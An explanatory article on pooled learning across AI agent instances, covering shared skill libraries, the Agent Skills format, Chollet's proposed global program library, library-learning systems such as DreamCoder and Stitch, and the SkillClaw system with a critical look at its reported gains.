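# Pooled learning across AI instances: shared libraries of discovered abstractions, the proposals and their open problems

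## What pooled learning across AI instances is

In pooled learning, what one running copy of an AI system learns changes how other copies behave. The idea mostly concerns AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools, running code and reading the results. A company that offers an agent runs many copies of it at once for different users, and by default each copy starts without knowing what the others have worked out. Researchers have proposed several ways to change this, most of which involve a common store where software saves what many solutions have in common so that every copy can use it.

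Suppose three bookkeepers, in Munich, Chicago and Tokyo, each ask an agent to reconcile a month of supplier invoices with the payments in a bank account. The German invoices write 3 April 2026 as 03.04.2026 and use amounts such as 1.234,56 euros. The American invoices put the month before the day and swap the comma and the point. The Japanese invoices put the year first, and their yen amounts have no decimals. An agent that misreads any of this will match the wrong payments or none, so each agent writes a short routine that converts dates and amounts to a single format. The three routines do nearly the same work, but none is shared, so when a fourth bookkeeper, in Toronto, asks for the same thing a week later, her agent writes the routine again.

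*Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) lists data retrieval, information extraction and code modification among the subtasks that agents repeatedly perform and that someone has to specify again each time.

Each of the four agents in the example is an instance, meaning one running copy of an AI system that works for one user or on one task. All four run on the same backbone model, the language model that does their reading, reasoning and writing. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers inside its neural network, but in ordinary use the weights stay fixed while an instance works. An abstraction is a piece of a solution that is general enough to reuse in other tasks. For example, a date routine that takes the order of day and month as a setting is an abstraction, but a routine that can only read the Munich suppliers' invoices is too specific to be one.

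A shared library is a store of abstractions that many instances read from and contribute to. Each item in it, called an entry, may be a program, a written skill or a record of experience. A skill tells an agent how to do a kind of task, through instructions, code or both. The research literature uses "skill" more loosely. Li (2026) surveyed 124 papers in *Dynamic Agent Skills* and found the word used for six different things: executable programs, lessons in plain language, packaged folders of instructions, small sets of extra weights, stored traces of past sessions, and mere labels for what an agent can do.

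### The seven-step loop

For the Toronto bookkeeper to benefit from the other three, seven steps have to take place: solve, record, detect, abstract, validate, distribute and retrieve.

The three earlier instances have already solved the problem. Recording means keeping each session's trajectory, which is the full record of the request, the agent's actions, the results its tools returned and the final answer. The trajectory is more useful than the finished routine alone because it also includes the mistakes. If the Chicago instance first read the day as the month, found payments that seemed to precede their invoices, and started again, that mistake and its correction are worth passing on. But the trajectory also contains suppliers' names, prices and bank details, which the bookkeeper may have no right to share.

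Detection means comparing trajectories and finding that three stretches of work have the same purpose. A search for similar text would miss this if one instance wrote Python, another wrote a spreadsheet formula, and the third corrected the dates line by line. Ling and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for duplicates among published skills. They converted each skill's name and description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, but closeness between the lists did not reliably separate true duplicates from loosely related skills. For their main results, they matched skills by name instead.

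Abstracting means keeping what the three solutions have in common and turning their differences (the order of day and month, the decimal mark and the currency) into settings. Consolidation means merging several instances' findings into one general entry, and it involves choices. Suppose the Munich instance converted foreign amounts at the exchange rate on the invoice date and the Tokyo instance used the rate on the payment date, each as its user wanted. The general entry can make the date of the rate a setting too. If it fixes one rule for everyone, some users will get wrong totals without an error message.

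The merged routine then goes through a validation gate, a test that a proposed change must pass before it reaches other instances. The gate could run the routine on the invoices from the three original sessions and compare its output with the results the bookkeepers accepted. That would catch a crude mistake in the merging, but it would not test the routine on invoices from Toronto, where some suppliers write the day first and others write the month first.

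Distribution puts the entry where other instances can reach it, ideally with its provenance, the record of where it came from and which earlier work it builds on. The Toronto instance still has to retrieve the entry by picking it out from what may be thousands, usually based on a short description. The Decoder's *Agent skills look great in benchmarks but fall apart under realistic conditions* describes a test in which most of the benefit of skills disappeared once agents had to search 34,198 real ones for themselves.

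Li divides the life of a skill into eight stages. The first five are much like the loop: gathering evidence, proposing an entry, verifying it, storing it and retrieving it. The other three are maintenance, distillation (moving what the library holds into other forms, such as a model's weights) and governance. These later stages matter because the loop runs repeatedly and entries can go out of date. An entry that passed every test can give wrong answers after a bank changes the layout of its statements or a country changes its currency. Li calls a library dynamic if its contents or organisation can change as agents gather evidence. Li writes the library at time *t* as *L*ₜ and treats the step from *L*ₜ to *L*ₜ₊₁ as a learning rule. This counts as learning even if the backbone model's weights stay the same, because later instances act differently when they read from the changed library.

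### Private memory, agent teams and retraining

Three familiar techniques can be mistaken for pooled learning. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how agents improve after their initial training, provides most of the terms for telling them apart.

Pooled learning passes what one user's instances have learned to another user's instances. Many agents already have long-term memory, which persists between sessions, but this alone isn't pooled learning. With long-term memory, the Munich agent can start next month's reconciliation with a record of which exchange rate its user prefers and which supplier always omits the invoice number. That saves the Munich bookkeeper some explaining but doesn't help the one in Toronto.

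The instances in the bookkeeping example have no task in common and need never run at the same time. In a multi-agent system, by contrast, several agents exchange information as they divide up a single task. One might read the invoices while another queries the bank and a third writes the report. When they finish, they need not leave anything for anyone else to use.

Retraining by the developer comes closer to pooled learning. The developer adjusts the weights using new data and releases a new version of the model. If the data include users' sessions, what one user's instance learned may well reach everybody. But the developer decides what goes in and when the new version comes out, and the finding is spread over billions of weights, so nobody can point to the date routine in the new model, correct its treatment of yen, or withdraw it. Retraining is also expensive, and Jiang and colleagues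 note the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Changing a tool or library outside the model costs less and leaves the model as it was, but the model's abilities then limit what the addition can achieve.

The line between pooled learning and retraining is blurry. Some forms of training take less compute than full retraining, such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which according to Jiang and colleagues typically matches full retraining on a task while updating less than 1% of a model's parameters. Some proposals for pooled learning would have instances produce small weight changes of this kind and merge them. Unlike the changes in an ordinary new release, these would come from the instances' own work, through a standing procedure.

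### Agent Skills, the part that already exists

One piece of the loop is already very widely used. Agent Skills is a format for packaging know-how so that different agents can load it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched it in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) records that the company transferred the standard to that foundation on 22 October 2026. The foundation operates under the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic founded it with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

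Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder containing at least a SKILL.md file. The file begins with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The rest of the file gives instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents, and assets such as templates. A skill for the bookkeepers might have the description "Converts dates and amounts on supplier invoices to one format. Use when reconciling invoices from several countries", a page of advice on ambiguous dates, and a Python script for the conversion.

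An agent loads such a folder in stages. At the start of a session it reads only the name and description of each available skill, which take up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models process text). When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole SKILL.md, which should stay below 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files only if it needs them. It can also run a script without loading the code into the model's working text. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF forms whose script extracts the fields. The agent runs the script without seeing its code or the full PDF, and the same input always gives the same output.

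*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the same structure as a triple *S* = (*M*, *R*, *C*), where *M* is the main instruction document, *R* the supporting resources and *C* the conditions under which the skill applies. In the Agent Skills format, *C* amounts to a short paragraph of prose, and whether the Toronto instance opens the invoice skill depends largely on how well someone wrote that paragraph.

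The format spread quickly. Most of the counts come from skills.sh, a public registry run by the software company Vercel. Users can install a skill from it with a single command, according to Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*. Ling and colleagues counted 2,179 skills there on 16 January 2026 and 40,285 on 5 February. Two weeks later, *Skills Night* (Qu, 2026) reported over 69,000 skills and 2 million installations. By the time of the donation in October, the foundation's announcement, *Agent Skills* (Jones), reported over 1 million published skills, nearly 280 million installations and more than 70 agent platforms that support the format, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code.

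These totals average about 280 installations per skill, but the installations are unevenly distributed. *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* (2026), an article on the directory site APIs.io, cites Vercel's own report that the 375 most popular skills account for 62% of installations and that nearly half of all skills have exactly one. A skill with one installation may be installed only on its author's computer. Installation counts also don't measure use, since an agent can have a skill installed for months without using it.

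As far as anyone can tell, people write and install most of these skills. Jones writes that "the expertise in a skill comes from people," and her examples support this. When a review at BetterFutureLabs turns up a recurring problem that the team's code-review skill missed, the engineers amend the skill and send the new version to everyone. At the agency Brainlabs, employees submit skills through the note-taking tool Notion, and colleagues review them before they go out to the agents. Both firms run something like the full loop, with people detecting, abstracting and validating. Agents help with drafting. Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to write down what worked and what went wrong as a skill, so some unknown share of the million skills is partly machine-written, though a person has to think of asking. The same article mentioned agents that create, edit and evaluate skills by themselves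 only as a hope for later.

Agent Skills therefore covers the distribution half of the loop but not the discovery half. Nothing in the format compares the Munich, Chicago and Tokyo sessions or finds the routine they share. The specification's validation tool checks only that the opening lines of SKILL.md are well formed and follow the naming rules, so a skill that misreads every yen amount would pass. In Ling and colleagues' February snapshot of the registry, 46.3% of the skills shared a name with at least one other listing, ignoring capital letters and special characters. This is a rough measure of duplication, because two skills with the same name may do different things, and names that recur over a hundred times suggest automated reposting more than a hundred people with the same idea. Even so, a registry that merged what its contributors have in common would be unlikely to contain this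 many repeated names.

Deriving skills from agents' past runs is missing in practice, but Zhou and colleagues call it the most heavily studied way of obtaining them. They consider skills written by people precise, especially on tacit judgement and safety rules, but hard to scale because writing and maintaining them by hand is slow. The research is also very new. Li's survey, which closed at the end of May 2026, covers 124 papers, 103 of them from that year.

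### What to share, and what divides the proposals

Proposals for pooled learning differ first in what instances should share. Some researchers want instances to share programs, as in the global library that François Chollet has proposed. Others prefer written skills, as in SkillClaw, which revises a common set of skills using the sessions of many users. A third approach is to merge what instances learn into one set of weights. A precedent is federated learning, which trains a common model across many devices while each device keeps its own data. Others oppose all three approaches and think that instances should share as little as possible, and that what an agent learns should stay with the user it learned it from. The four views also differ on five questions. Do instances reuse what a library stores, and does it help them? Does an instance learn more from others than from its own experience?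 Can a library stay consistent while many instances change it? How can its keepers stop a harmful entry from reaching everyone? Who deserves credit when an entry helps, and what do the contributors get for it?

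## The case for a shared library of programs

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning software and the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, has argued since 2017 that AI systems should store what they learn as programs in a common library. His essay *The future of deep learning*, written for Keras in May of that year and described by him as speculation throughout, starts from the way programmers share code. Once one engineer has packaged code for sending web requests from Python, others download it rather than write their own. Chollet expected AI systems to do this automatically. A system that kept writing similar subroutines (small programs that a larger program calls) for different tasks would write one general version and put it in a "global library". It would then build programs for new tasks largely out of stored parts.

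In 2017 Chollet was thinking of one system with many tasks. In the current edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, he extends the idea to many copies of a system. Every instance adds to the library and can use what is in it, so any problem "would only need to be solved once". In the bookkeeping example, the Toronto agent would find the date routine already in the library.

How much work this would save depends on how much problems overlap, and Chollet thinks they overlap a great deal. His "kaleidoscope hypothesis" is that experience is made of a fairly small number of basic ideas recurring in new combinations, much as a kaleidoscope produces endless patterns from a few glass beads. If he is right, a library filled by millions of instances would soon hold most of the useful parts and grow slowly after that. But his evidence consists of analogies, such as the likeness between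 ice crystals and silica crystals, which don't show how many parts ordinary office work requires. If every tenth supplier has a quirk that no other supplier shares, agents will keep writing new code however large the library becomes.

Chollet divides intelligence into acquiring abstractions and recombining them to handle new situations. He thinks that large language models acquire abstractions inefficiently and can't recombine them by themselves. Many researchers would dispute that, especially since later models reached high ARC-AGI scores without an explicit library. The case for a library doesn't depend on who is right, because even a model that can work out a date routine from scratch wastes effort by doing so every time, and may sometimes get it wrong.

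### Similarity and exact structure

Chollet's preference for programs comes from a distinction between two ways of forming an abstraction. The first, which he calls value-centric, works by similarity. Someone who finds many beetles in a garden might sort them into types, form an idea of a typical member of each, and classify a new beetle by the type it most resembles. Neural networks learn in a similar way, by placing examples in a mathematical space where similar things lie close together. They handle a new case well if it lies near the cases they trained on. An agent uses this kind of abstraction when it recognises a scanned page as a German invoice from its general look.

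The second kind, program-centric abstraction, requires structure to match exactly. A program can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are operations and whose links show which operation feeds which. Two programs share an abstraction if part of one graph is identical to part of the other, which mathematicians call a subgraph isomorphism. Suppose the Munich agent wrote `total(convert(rows, day-first))` and the Chicago agent wrote `match(convert(rows, month-first), payments)`. One program adds up amounts and the other looks for payments, so as wholes they aren't very similar. But both contain the abstraction `convert(rows, …)`, which has a gap where the date order goes.

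According to Chollet, similarity takes a lot of experience to become reliable, while an exact match can work from as few as two examples. An exact match also generalises further. In his example, a neural network trained on a great deal of data to sort lists of five numbers still makes occasional mistakes and needs retraining for lists of ten, while a sorting program of a few lines works on a list of any length. Similarity works better for perception. A programmer who tried to recognise handwritten digits with explicit rules might write thousands of lines and still misread one digit in ten.

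He therefore wants the library to hold both ordinary code and trained neural modules. A neural module might, for instance, read the text off a scanned invoice before the code converts the dates. He concedes that the two kinds lie on a spectrum, since a large enough network can approximate many programs and a program can calculate distances.

The sorting example concerns what a network can do internally. A language model that sorts badly that way can still write a correct sorting program and run it, as the agents in the bookkeeping example do. So the distinction doesn't prove that deep learning can't produce program-like abstractions. It is a better reason for storing abstractions as programs, because a stored program does the same thing each time and software can test it with little computation.

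### Choosing what to store

Any two programs have something in common, if only a plus sign, so a system needs a rule for deciding which shared fragments deserve an entry. The usual rule is compression. Given the solutions *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, choose the library *L* that minimises

size(*L*) + size(*s*₁ | *L*) + … + size(*s*ₙ | *L*)

where size(*L*) is the length of everything in the library and size(*s*ᵢ | *L*) is the length of the *i*th solution after the system has rewritten it using the library's entries. The first term discourages hoarding, and the others reward entries that shorten many solutions.

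Suppose the date conversion takes 12 symbols to write out. Storing it in the library takes 13, because it also needs a one-symbol name. Each use then takes 3 symbols, one for the name and two for the settings.

| Uses | Symbols without the entry | Symbols with the entry | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 + 3 = 16 | −4 |
| 2 | 24 | 13 + 6 = 19 | 5 |
| 3 | 36 | 13 + 9 = 22 | 14 |

Storing the entry saves 9*n* − 13 symbols over *n* uses, so there is a net saving from the second use onward. If the Munich, Chicago and Tokyo bookkeepers each need the conversion once, none of their agents has reason to store it, because each would lose 4 symbols. A system with access to all three sessions would save 14 symbols by storing it once. The simplest argument for pooling is that some fragments are worth keeping only when someone counts their uses across users.

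The argument is weaker for work that each user repeats. If each of the three needs the conversion four times, each agent alone would store it and save 23 symbols, or 69 in total. A common entry with twelve uses would save 95. The difference of 26 is simply the cost of two duplicate copies. Pooling gains most, relative to separate learning, on problems that are rare for any one person and common across many people. (It also brings the benefit forward, since a new user doesn't have to solve the problem even once.)

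The same sum limits how general an entry should be. A routine that fits only the Munich suppliers may be used only once, for a net loss of 4 symbols. A routine with eleven settings takes 12 symbols to call, as many as writing the conversion out, so it would never make up for the symbols needed to store it, however many people used it. Entries with a few settings for the things that vary fall between these extremes.

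Compression is also a useful guide to single problems. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a system that attempts puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's tests, by searching for programs that compress the puzzle data. They report that the system, which uses no neural network, scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles with about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. This modest score took very little computation, and it suggests that short descriptions often capture the intended rule.

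However, a fragment that compresses well can still be wrong. If all three agents had misread the yen amounts in the same way, the faulty fragment would compress their solutions as well as a sound one, and the rule would select it. The objective also gives a fragment from a throwaway calculation the same weight as one from a payroll. It is useful for proposing entries, but the validation gate has to check them.

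### What an entry does to a search

Shorter programs matter mainly because they are easier to find. Chollet's proposal relies on program synthesis, in which software searches through possible programs until one fits the requirements, usually a few examples of inputs and correct outputs. The number of possible programs grows very rapidly with their length. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of the field, calls this the main obstacle in classical program synthesis, and Chollet accepts that it currently limits the technique to very short programs.

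If a toy language has 20 primitives, or basic operations, and a task's solution is a string of 8 of them, a blind search has 20⁸ candidates, or 25.6 billion, assuming every string is a valid program. Adding 5 good library entries might shorten the solution to 4 steps. The search would then have 25 choices at each step, but only 25⁴ candidates, or 390,625, which is 65,536 times fewer. A computer that tests a million programs a second would need about seven hours for the first search and less than half a second for the second.

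The entries slow the search on tasks where they don't help. The solution still has 8 steps, but each step now has 25 choices instead of 20. Since 25⁸ is about 6 times 20⁸, a search that took seven hours now takes about 42. Researchers have long called this the utility problem, where considering stored knowledge can take more time than it saves.

Failures are so slow that they weigh heavily in the average. In this example, the entries reduce total search time only if they help on more than about 83% of tasks. A system can avoid most of the loss by alternating between two searches, one with the entries and one without, and stopping when either succeeds. This at most doubles the time of the faster search, which is negligible on the tasks where the entries help, since those searches take only half a second.

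A global library would be harder to search. Suppose it held a million entries, about as many as there are published skills in the Agent Skills format. A blind search for a two-step solution would then have a trillion candidates (a million squared), about 40 times the 25.6 billion it would have with no library. The library would help blind search only if a single entry solved the whole task, so its usefulness depends on narrowing the choice of entries before the search begins.

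Chollet proposes using a neural network's sense of similarity to guide the search for a program's exact structure. An experienced programmer thinks of a handful of approaches rather than considering every possible program, and Chollet thinks a network trained on millions of successful searches could develop a comparable intuition. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes a design in which a network proposes promising parts from the library, a symbolic search assembles them into a program for the task, and any new abstraction goes back into the library.

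DeepCoder, an early system, shows the principle on a small scale. As *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* explains, its network takes examples of inputs and outputs and estimates which functions the solution probably contains. An ordinary search then tries programs with those functions first. If such a network could reliably pick 5 relevant entries out of a million, the search would be back to 25 choices per step. If it left out the one entry the task needed, the library would not help the search.

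### DreamCoder, Stitch, LILO and Pang's ARC entry

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, is the best-known system that builds a library by this kind of compression. It starts with a few primitives and a collection of tasks, each given as input-output examples, and then alternates between "wake" and "sleep" phases.

In the wake phase, the system tries to solve the tasks. A neural network estimates from each task's examples which primitives and library entries are likely to help, and a search tries programs in order of their estimated probability. The search solves some tasks and runs out of time on others.

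Sleep has two parts. In the first, abstraction, the system compares its solutions and adds the fragments that best compress them. Shared fragments aren't always visible at first. For example, 5 + 5 and 9 + 9 have no number in common, but each is a doubling routine applied to a different number. DreamCoder therefore considers many ways of rewriting its solutions before it chooses an entry. (It measures length in terms of probability, so that a program counts as short if the current library makes it likely.)

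The second part of sleep, dreaming, trains the neural network. Some of the training material comes from tasks the system has already solved. The system makes up the rest by assembling random programs from the library and running them on inputs. Each run produces a new task with one known solution, the program that was run. The network therefore trains on new library entries even when few real tasks have used them.

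Better entries shorten the solutions to harder tasks, so DreamCoder solves more of them in the next wake phase and has more to compress in the next sleep phase. Entries also build on earlier entries. When working on lists of numbers, DreamCoder built a routine for finding the *n*th largest number from simpler routines it had already stored, then sorted lists by calling that routine once for each position. Written in the original primitives, the same program would have been far too long for the search to find. Ellis and colleagues also applied the system to other tasks, including drawing figures, planning towers of blocks and recovering formulas from physics.

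These results support the central mechanism in Chollet's proposal, that a system can find its own abstractions and solve harder problems because of them. They don't show that a single library would work for every kind of task. DreamCoder learned a separate library for each kind, starting from primitives the researchers had picked, so it never had to search through text-editing routines to write a drawing program.

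Considering so many rewritten versions of every solution is also slow and takes a lot of memory. *Top-down synthesis for library learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023) describes Stitch, a faster way to find the fragments. Stitch starts with a pattern that is a single gap, which matches everything, and fills in one piece at a time. The pattern might become `convert(…, …)` and then `convert(rows, …)`. Each addition makes the pattern more specific, so it can't match in more places than before. This lets Stitch calculate the most that any further version of the pattern could save. If that is less than the saving from the best pattern found so far, Stitch stops extending the pattern, without losing the best answer.

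The gain in speed matters for pooling because a library that serves many users would have to compare far more solutions than any laboratory experiment. But Stitch and DreamCoder both compare only how programs are built, so they treat 5 + 5 and 2 × 5 as different calculations even though the results are the same. They would therefore fail to match the Munich agent's Python routine with another agent's spreadsheet formula for the same task, unless something first translated both into one language and wrote them in a standard way.

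*LILO: Learning interpretable libraries by compressing and documenting code* adds language models to the process. A language model helps to write solutions, Stitch finds the fragments they share, and the language model then gives each fragment a readable name and a short description based on examples of its use. A name such as `convert_invoice_dates` gives both people and language models a better idea of when to use a routine than a label like `fn_47`, which a compression algorithm might otherwise leave. However, the description may be wrong, in which case the model will call a working routine in the wrong place.

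Eric Pang's 2025 entry for ARC-AGI relied even more on language models. It kept a library of programs from one puzzle to the next. For each puzzle, the system found stored programs that came close to producing the right output and showed them to a language model, which tried to write a better one. The system could then add the new program to the library as a starting point for later puzzles. Unlike DreamCoder, it stored whole programs and left the language model to choose which parts to reuse. This avoids the difficult search for exact fragments, but the same useful piece may be repeated in dozens of programs and can't be corrected in one place.

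It is hard to tell from a good score how much the library contributed, because these systems also use a capable language model and make many attempts at each puzzle. Some later studies of learned libraries found that new solutions rarely used anything from the library.

### Ndea

Chollet founded a laboratory, Ndea, with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to pursue deep learning and program synthesis together. They had set out the approach in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), an article for the ARC Prize, a competition they run, and argued there that deep learning alone would not be enough to win. When the laboratory opened in January 2025, Chollet gave it a "small but real chance" of a breakthrough (The Decoder, *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*). *Ndea*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor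 Y Combinator, lists a team of 15 and describes the laboratory's aims but gives no results.

Ndea's most public product has been a podcast, *Abstract Synthesis*, in which researchers in the field discuss their papers. Ellis appeared in April 2026 to talk about DreamCoder. The same month, Ndea posted part of an interview in which Chollet said the lab was building an alternative to deep learning called "Symbolic Descent". The name suggests a counterpart to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights in small steps, but with programs in place of weights. Outsiders can't judge from the name and the stated aim whether the method works.

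Program synthesis usually requires someone to design the small programming language in which the search takes place. This is laborious, and a language designed for one field may be useless in another. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, a paper with one author from Ndea, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) present a neural network that learns its own language from examples.

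Macfarlane and colleagues tested the network on the DeepCoder set of programming problems. The network was trained only on inputs and outputs, whereas several rival systems were also trained on the correct programs. It did substantially better than two of these rivals and about as well as a third, ExeDec. This matters for a global library because somebody has to choose the primitives that all the entries are built from, and people are unlikely to choose well in advance for every kind of work. But a language inside a network is harder for people to read than Python, and one of the main reasons to store programs is that people can inspect and correct them.

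### From many tasks to many users

The experiments with DreamCoder, Stitch, LILO and Pang's system each ran a single system on a set of benchmark problems. Macfarlane and colleagues used a similar benchmark. What these systems learned on one task could help with another, which is necessary for pooled learning, but the experiments did not involve separate users, so no person's instance passed anything to another's.

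Who needed a fragment doesn't affect the compression sum, because the fragment saves the same number of symbols either way, but it matters more for the conditions under which the sum works. All of DreamCoder's solutions within one field use the same primitives, so shared fragments can match exactly. Agents that work for different people use different programming languages, file formats and tools, so their fragments may not match. Benchmark problems also come with correct answers to check a program against, whereas a bookkeeper's acceptance of a reconciliation shows at most that she noticed nothing wrong with it.

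Researchers tend to choose problems that have something in common, since a library could not otherwise help. Their experiments therefore can't establish how much ordinary work overlaps, which is what Chollet's kaleidoscope hypothesis is about. A company that runs agents for many customers could measure this overlap from its own records, if its customers allowed that. It would count the fragments that appear in several customers' sessions but only once in each, because no instance would have reason to store those on its own.

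## The case for shared written skills

A language model can recognise that a Python routine and a spreadsheet formula do the same job, which a search for exact matches can't. It can also write a page that explains the job to other agents. Supporters of shared written skills therefore want instances to share text, with code attached where it helps.

Text can also hold knowledge that isn't a computation. For example, one bank's export might leave out the invoice number on refunds, or an accounting system might accept uploads only from a certain folder. An agent that doesn't know this may waste an hour finding out.

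Li compares the things researchers call skills by whether people can inspect them, edit them without retraining, and use them with a different backbone model. Folders in the SKILL.md format have all three properties. Program libraries come close, but they work only with models that can call the same software to run the code. Small sets of extra weights have none of these properties. They need a compatible base model, and people can find out what they contain only by testing how the model behaves with them.

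Correcting a faulty line in a shared skill file fixes it for every agent that loads the file, and a company can keep its library when it switches to another supplier's model.

Written skills are harder to test than code. Li points out that code allows tests with definite results, while written lessons depend on weaker checks, such as another model's opinion or how well later tasks go. An instruction like "confirm the currency before matching payments" has no output to compare with a correct answer. An agent may also read the instruction and ignore it.

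### Voyager's library

Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays Minecraft without human help, had one of the first skill libraries for language-model agents. It used GPT-4 without changing the model's weights. Its skills were programs, but it stored and retrieved them by their written descriptions.

GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's current abilities and surroundings, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a program to do it. After the program runs in the game, GPT-4 revises it using error messages and feedback, for example that the agent needs two more planks. A separate GPT-4 agent checks whether the task is complete, and if it is, the program goes into the library. If four rounds of revision don't work, the agent moves on to another task. For each new task, the agent retrieves the five stored programs that seem most relevant and can build new programs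 out of them.

Wang and colleagues tested the library by putting Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and giving it four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it. The library mainly saved time. The average for each task was between 18 and 21 rounds of prompting with the library, and between 26 and 36 without it.

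They also gave the library to AutoGPT, another agent program running on GPT-4. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in 4 with Voyager's library. Three attempts per task is very few, but the result was an early sign that one agent can use skills another has learned. AutoGPT only read from the library and added nothing to it.

According to Li, researchers extended skill libraries to web and software agents in 2025 and to packaged folders and public registries in 2026. Most self-improving systems still learn from one agent's history. A few, most clearly SkillClaw, pool the experience of many users.

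### How SkillClaw works

In *SkillClaw*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba describe a system designed for OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent that each user runs separately. OpenClaw users install skills from a central hub, and the skills stay the same however often they fail. When an agent finds a way around a fault, the solution is usually lost when the session ends.

SkillClaw revises its shared skills daily. Ma and colleagues write the update as *S*′ = Φ(*S*, *T*), where *S* is the current set of skills, *T* is the collection of trajectories from all users, and Φ is the procedure that produces the new set, *S*′, from both. The users never contact each other and their agents don't coordinate, so anything one agent learns reaches the others only through the skills.

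**Collecting sessions.** During the day, the agents upload the trajectory of each session, along with any reaction from the user. The trajectory is needed because most faults in skills are procedural, and the final answer won't show whether an agent put an argument in the wrong format, left out a check or called two tools in the wrong order. A language model then summarises each session in 8 to 15 sentences, and SkillClaw keeps the summary with a shortened trace of the steps.

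All sessions that used a given skill go into one group, so a session that used two skills appears in two groups. Sessions that used none form their own group. Suppose the invoice skill worked in Munich and Chicago but failed in Tokyo. The skill was the same each time, so the failure probably comes from something particular to the Tokyo invoices. Ma and colleagues call this a "natural ablation", after experiments in which researchers change one part of a system to see what it does. The comparison shows where a skill tends to fail, but it is less informative than a real ablation because the Tokyo invoices might be harder with or without the skill. To find out, researchers would have to run the same invoices with the skill and without it.

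An agent called the evolver reads each group of sessions together with the current text of the skill. It can refine the skill, create a new one for a procedure that no skill covers, or skip the group if the evidence is weak. If agents have been loading the skill for the wrong tasks, the evolver can change just the description. In the group of sessions that used no skill, it looks for procedures that are likely to recur and writes them up as new skills.

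The evolver considers successful and failed sessions together, so it can see which parts of a skill it must leave alone as well as what to correct. In the invoice example, it would keep the rules for dates and decimal marks, which worked in Munich and Chicago, and add that yen amounts have no decimals. An editor that saw only the Tokyo failure might rewrite the rule for amounts and break it for everyone else.

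Ma and colleagues published the evolver's instructions, which tell it to make small edits and to skip when in doubt. The instructions also distinguish faults in the skill from the agent's mistakes and from problems in the environment, such as an unreliable server. If a skill already gives the correct address for a service and the agent guessed a different one, the evolver should leave the skill unchanged. New skills should record facts about the environment, such as addresses, file formats and the quirks of particular tools, and leave out general advice that a capable model doesn't need.

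Before each edit, the evolver saves the skill's old version with a note on which sessions led to the change. This lets people trace where each skill came from and undo a bad edit, although in one of SkillClaw's two operating modes the history doesn't automatically carry over from one round to the next.

At night, SkillClaw picks relevant tasks from the day's sessions and runs the old and new versions of the skill on them in idle users' computing environments. A language model compares the results for success and stability. If the new version did better, it replaces the old one. Otherwise, SkillClaw keeps the new version on file as a rejected candidate.

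Each morning, all agents receive the same set of approved skills. Ma and colleagues conclude that the skills in use can't get worse over time, since only improvements pass the nightly comparison. That would be true if the comparison were always right, but an agent's results vary from run to run, so a harmful change will sometimes pass a test on a few tasks.

### What the SkillClaw experiment found

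Ma and colleagues simulated eight users over six days. The users' tasks came from WildClawBench, a set of 60 long tasks in six categories that agents carry out with real tools in Linux. Qwen3-Max did all the work, including the users' tasks, the evolver's edits and the nightly comparisons. Ma and colleagues report results for four of the six categories and leave productivity and coding tasks for a later version.

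| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | When the score rose, and what happened the night before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | Day 2, after a rewrite of a skill for summarising messages |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73% | 34.55% | Day 2 (to 30.00%), after a new check that input files exist; day 4, after a retest of unchanged skills |
| Creative synthesis | 11.57% | 21.80% | Day 2, after a new check of the working folder |
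| Safety and alignment | 24.00% | 32.00% | Day 5, after a retest of unchanged skills |

All four scores went up, but two of the five rises came without any change to the skills. In search, the score rose to 30.00% after the evolver's edits on the first night. It rose again to 34.55% after the third night, when SkillClaw only retested the existing skills and got a better result. In safety, SkillClaw accepted edits on each of the first three nights, but the score stayed at 24.00% through day 4. It reached 32.00% only after another retest of the same skills. These two rises, of 4.55 and 8 points, may be just measurement noise.

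The way SkillClaw keeps its scores makes this more likely. The daily figures follow the best set of skills found so far. In social interaction, SkillClaw retested unchanged skills on three nights, recorded each retest as a rejection, and left the score at exactly 60.34% from day 2 to day 6. If only better readings count, luck can raise a score but not lower it. If SkillClaw took six readings of an unchanged library, and they were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest would on average be about 6 points above the library's true score.

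The three rises on day 2 (6.33 points in social interaction, 7.27 in search and 10.23 in creative work) are more credible, because each followed a specific edit that could plausibly have caused it. For example, agents should fail less often if they check that a file exists before processing it. But these are single before-and-after comparisons without margins of error, and scores changed by similar amounts in the retests, when nothing had been edited. WildClawBench has an average of ten tasks per category and gives a task zero if the agent makes a critical error, so avoiding one such error could raise the score of a ten-task category by as much as 10 points.

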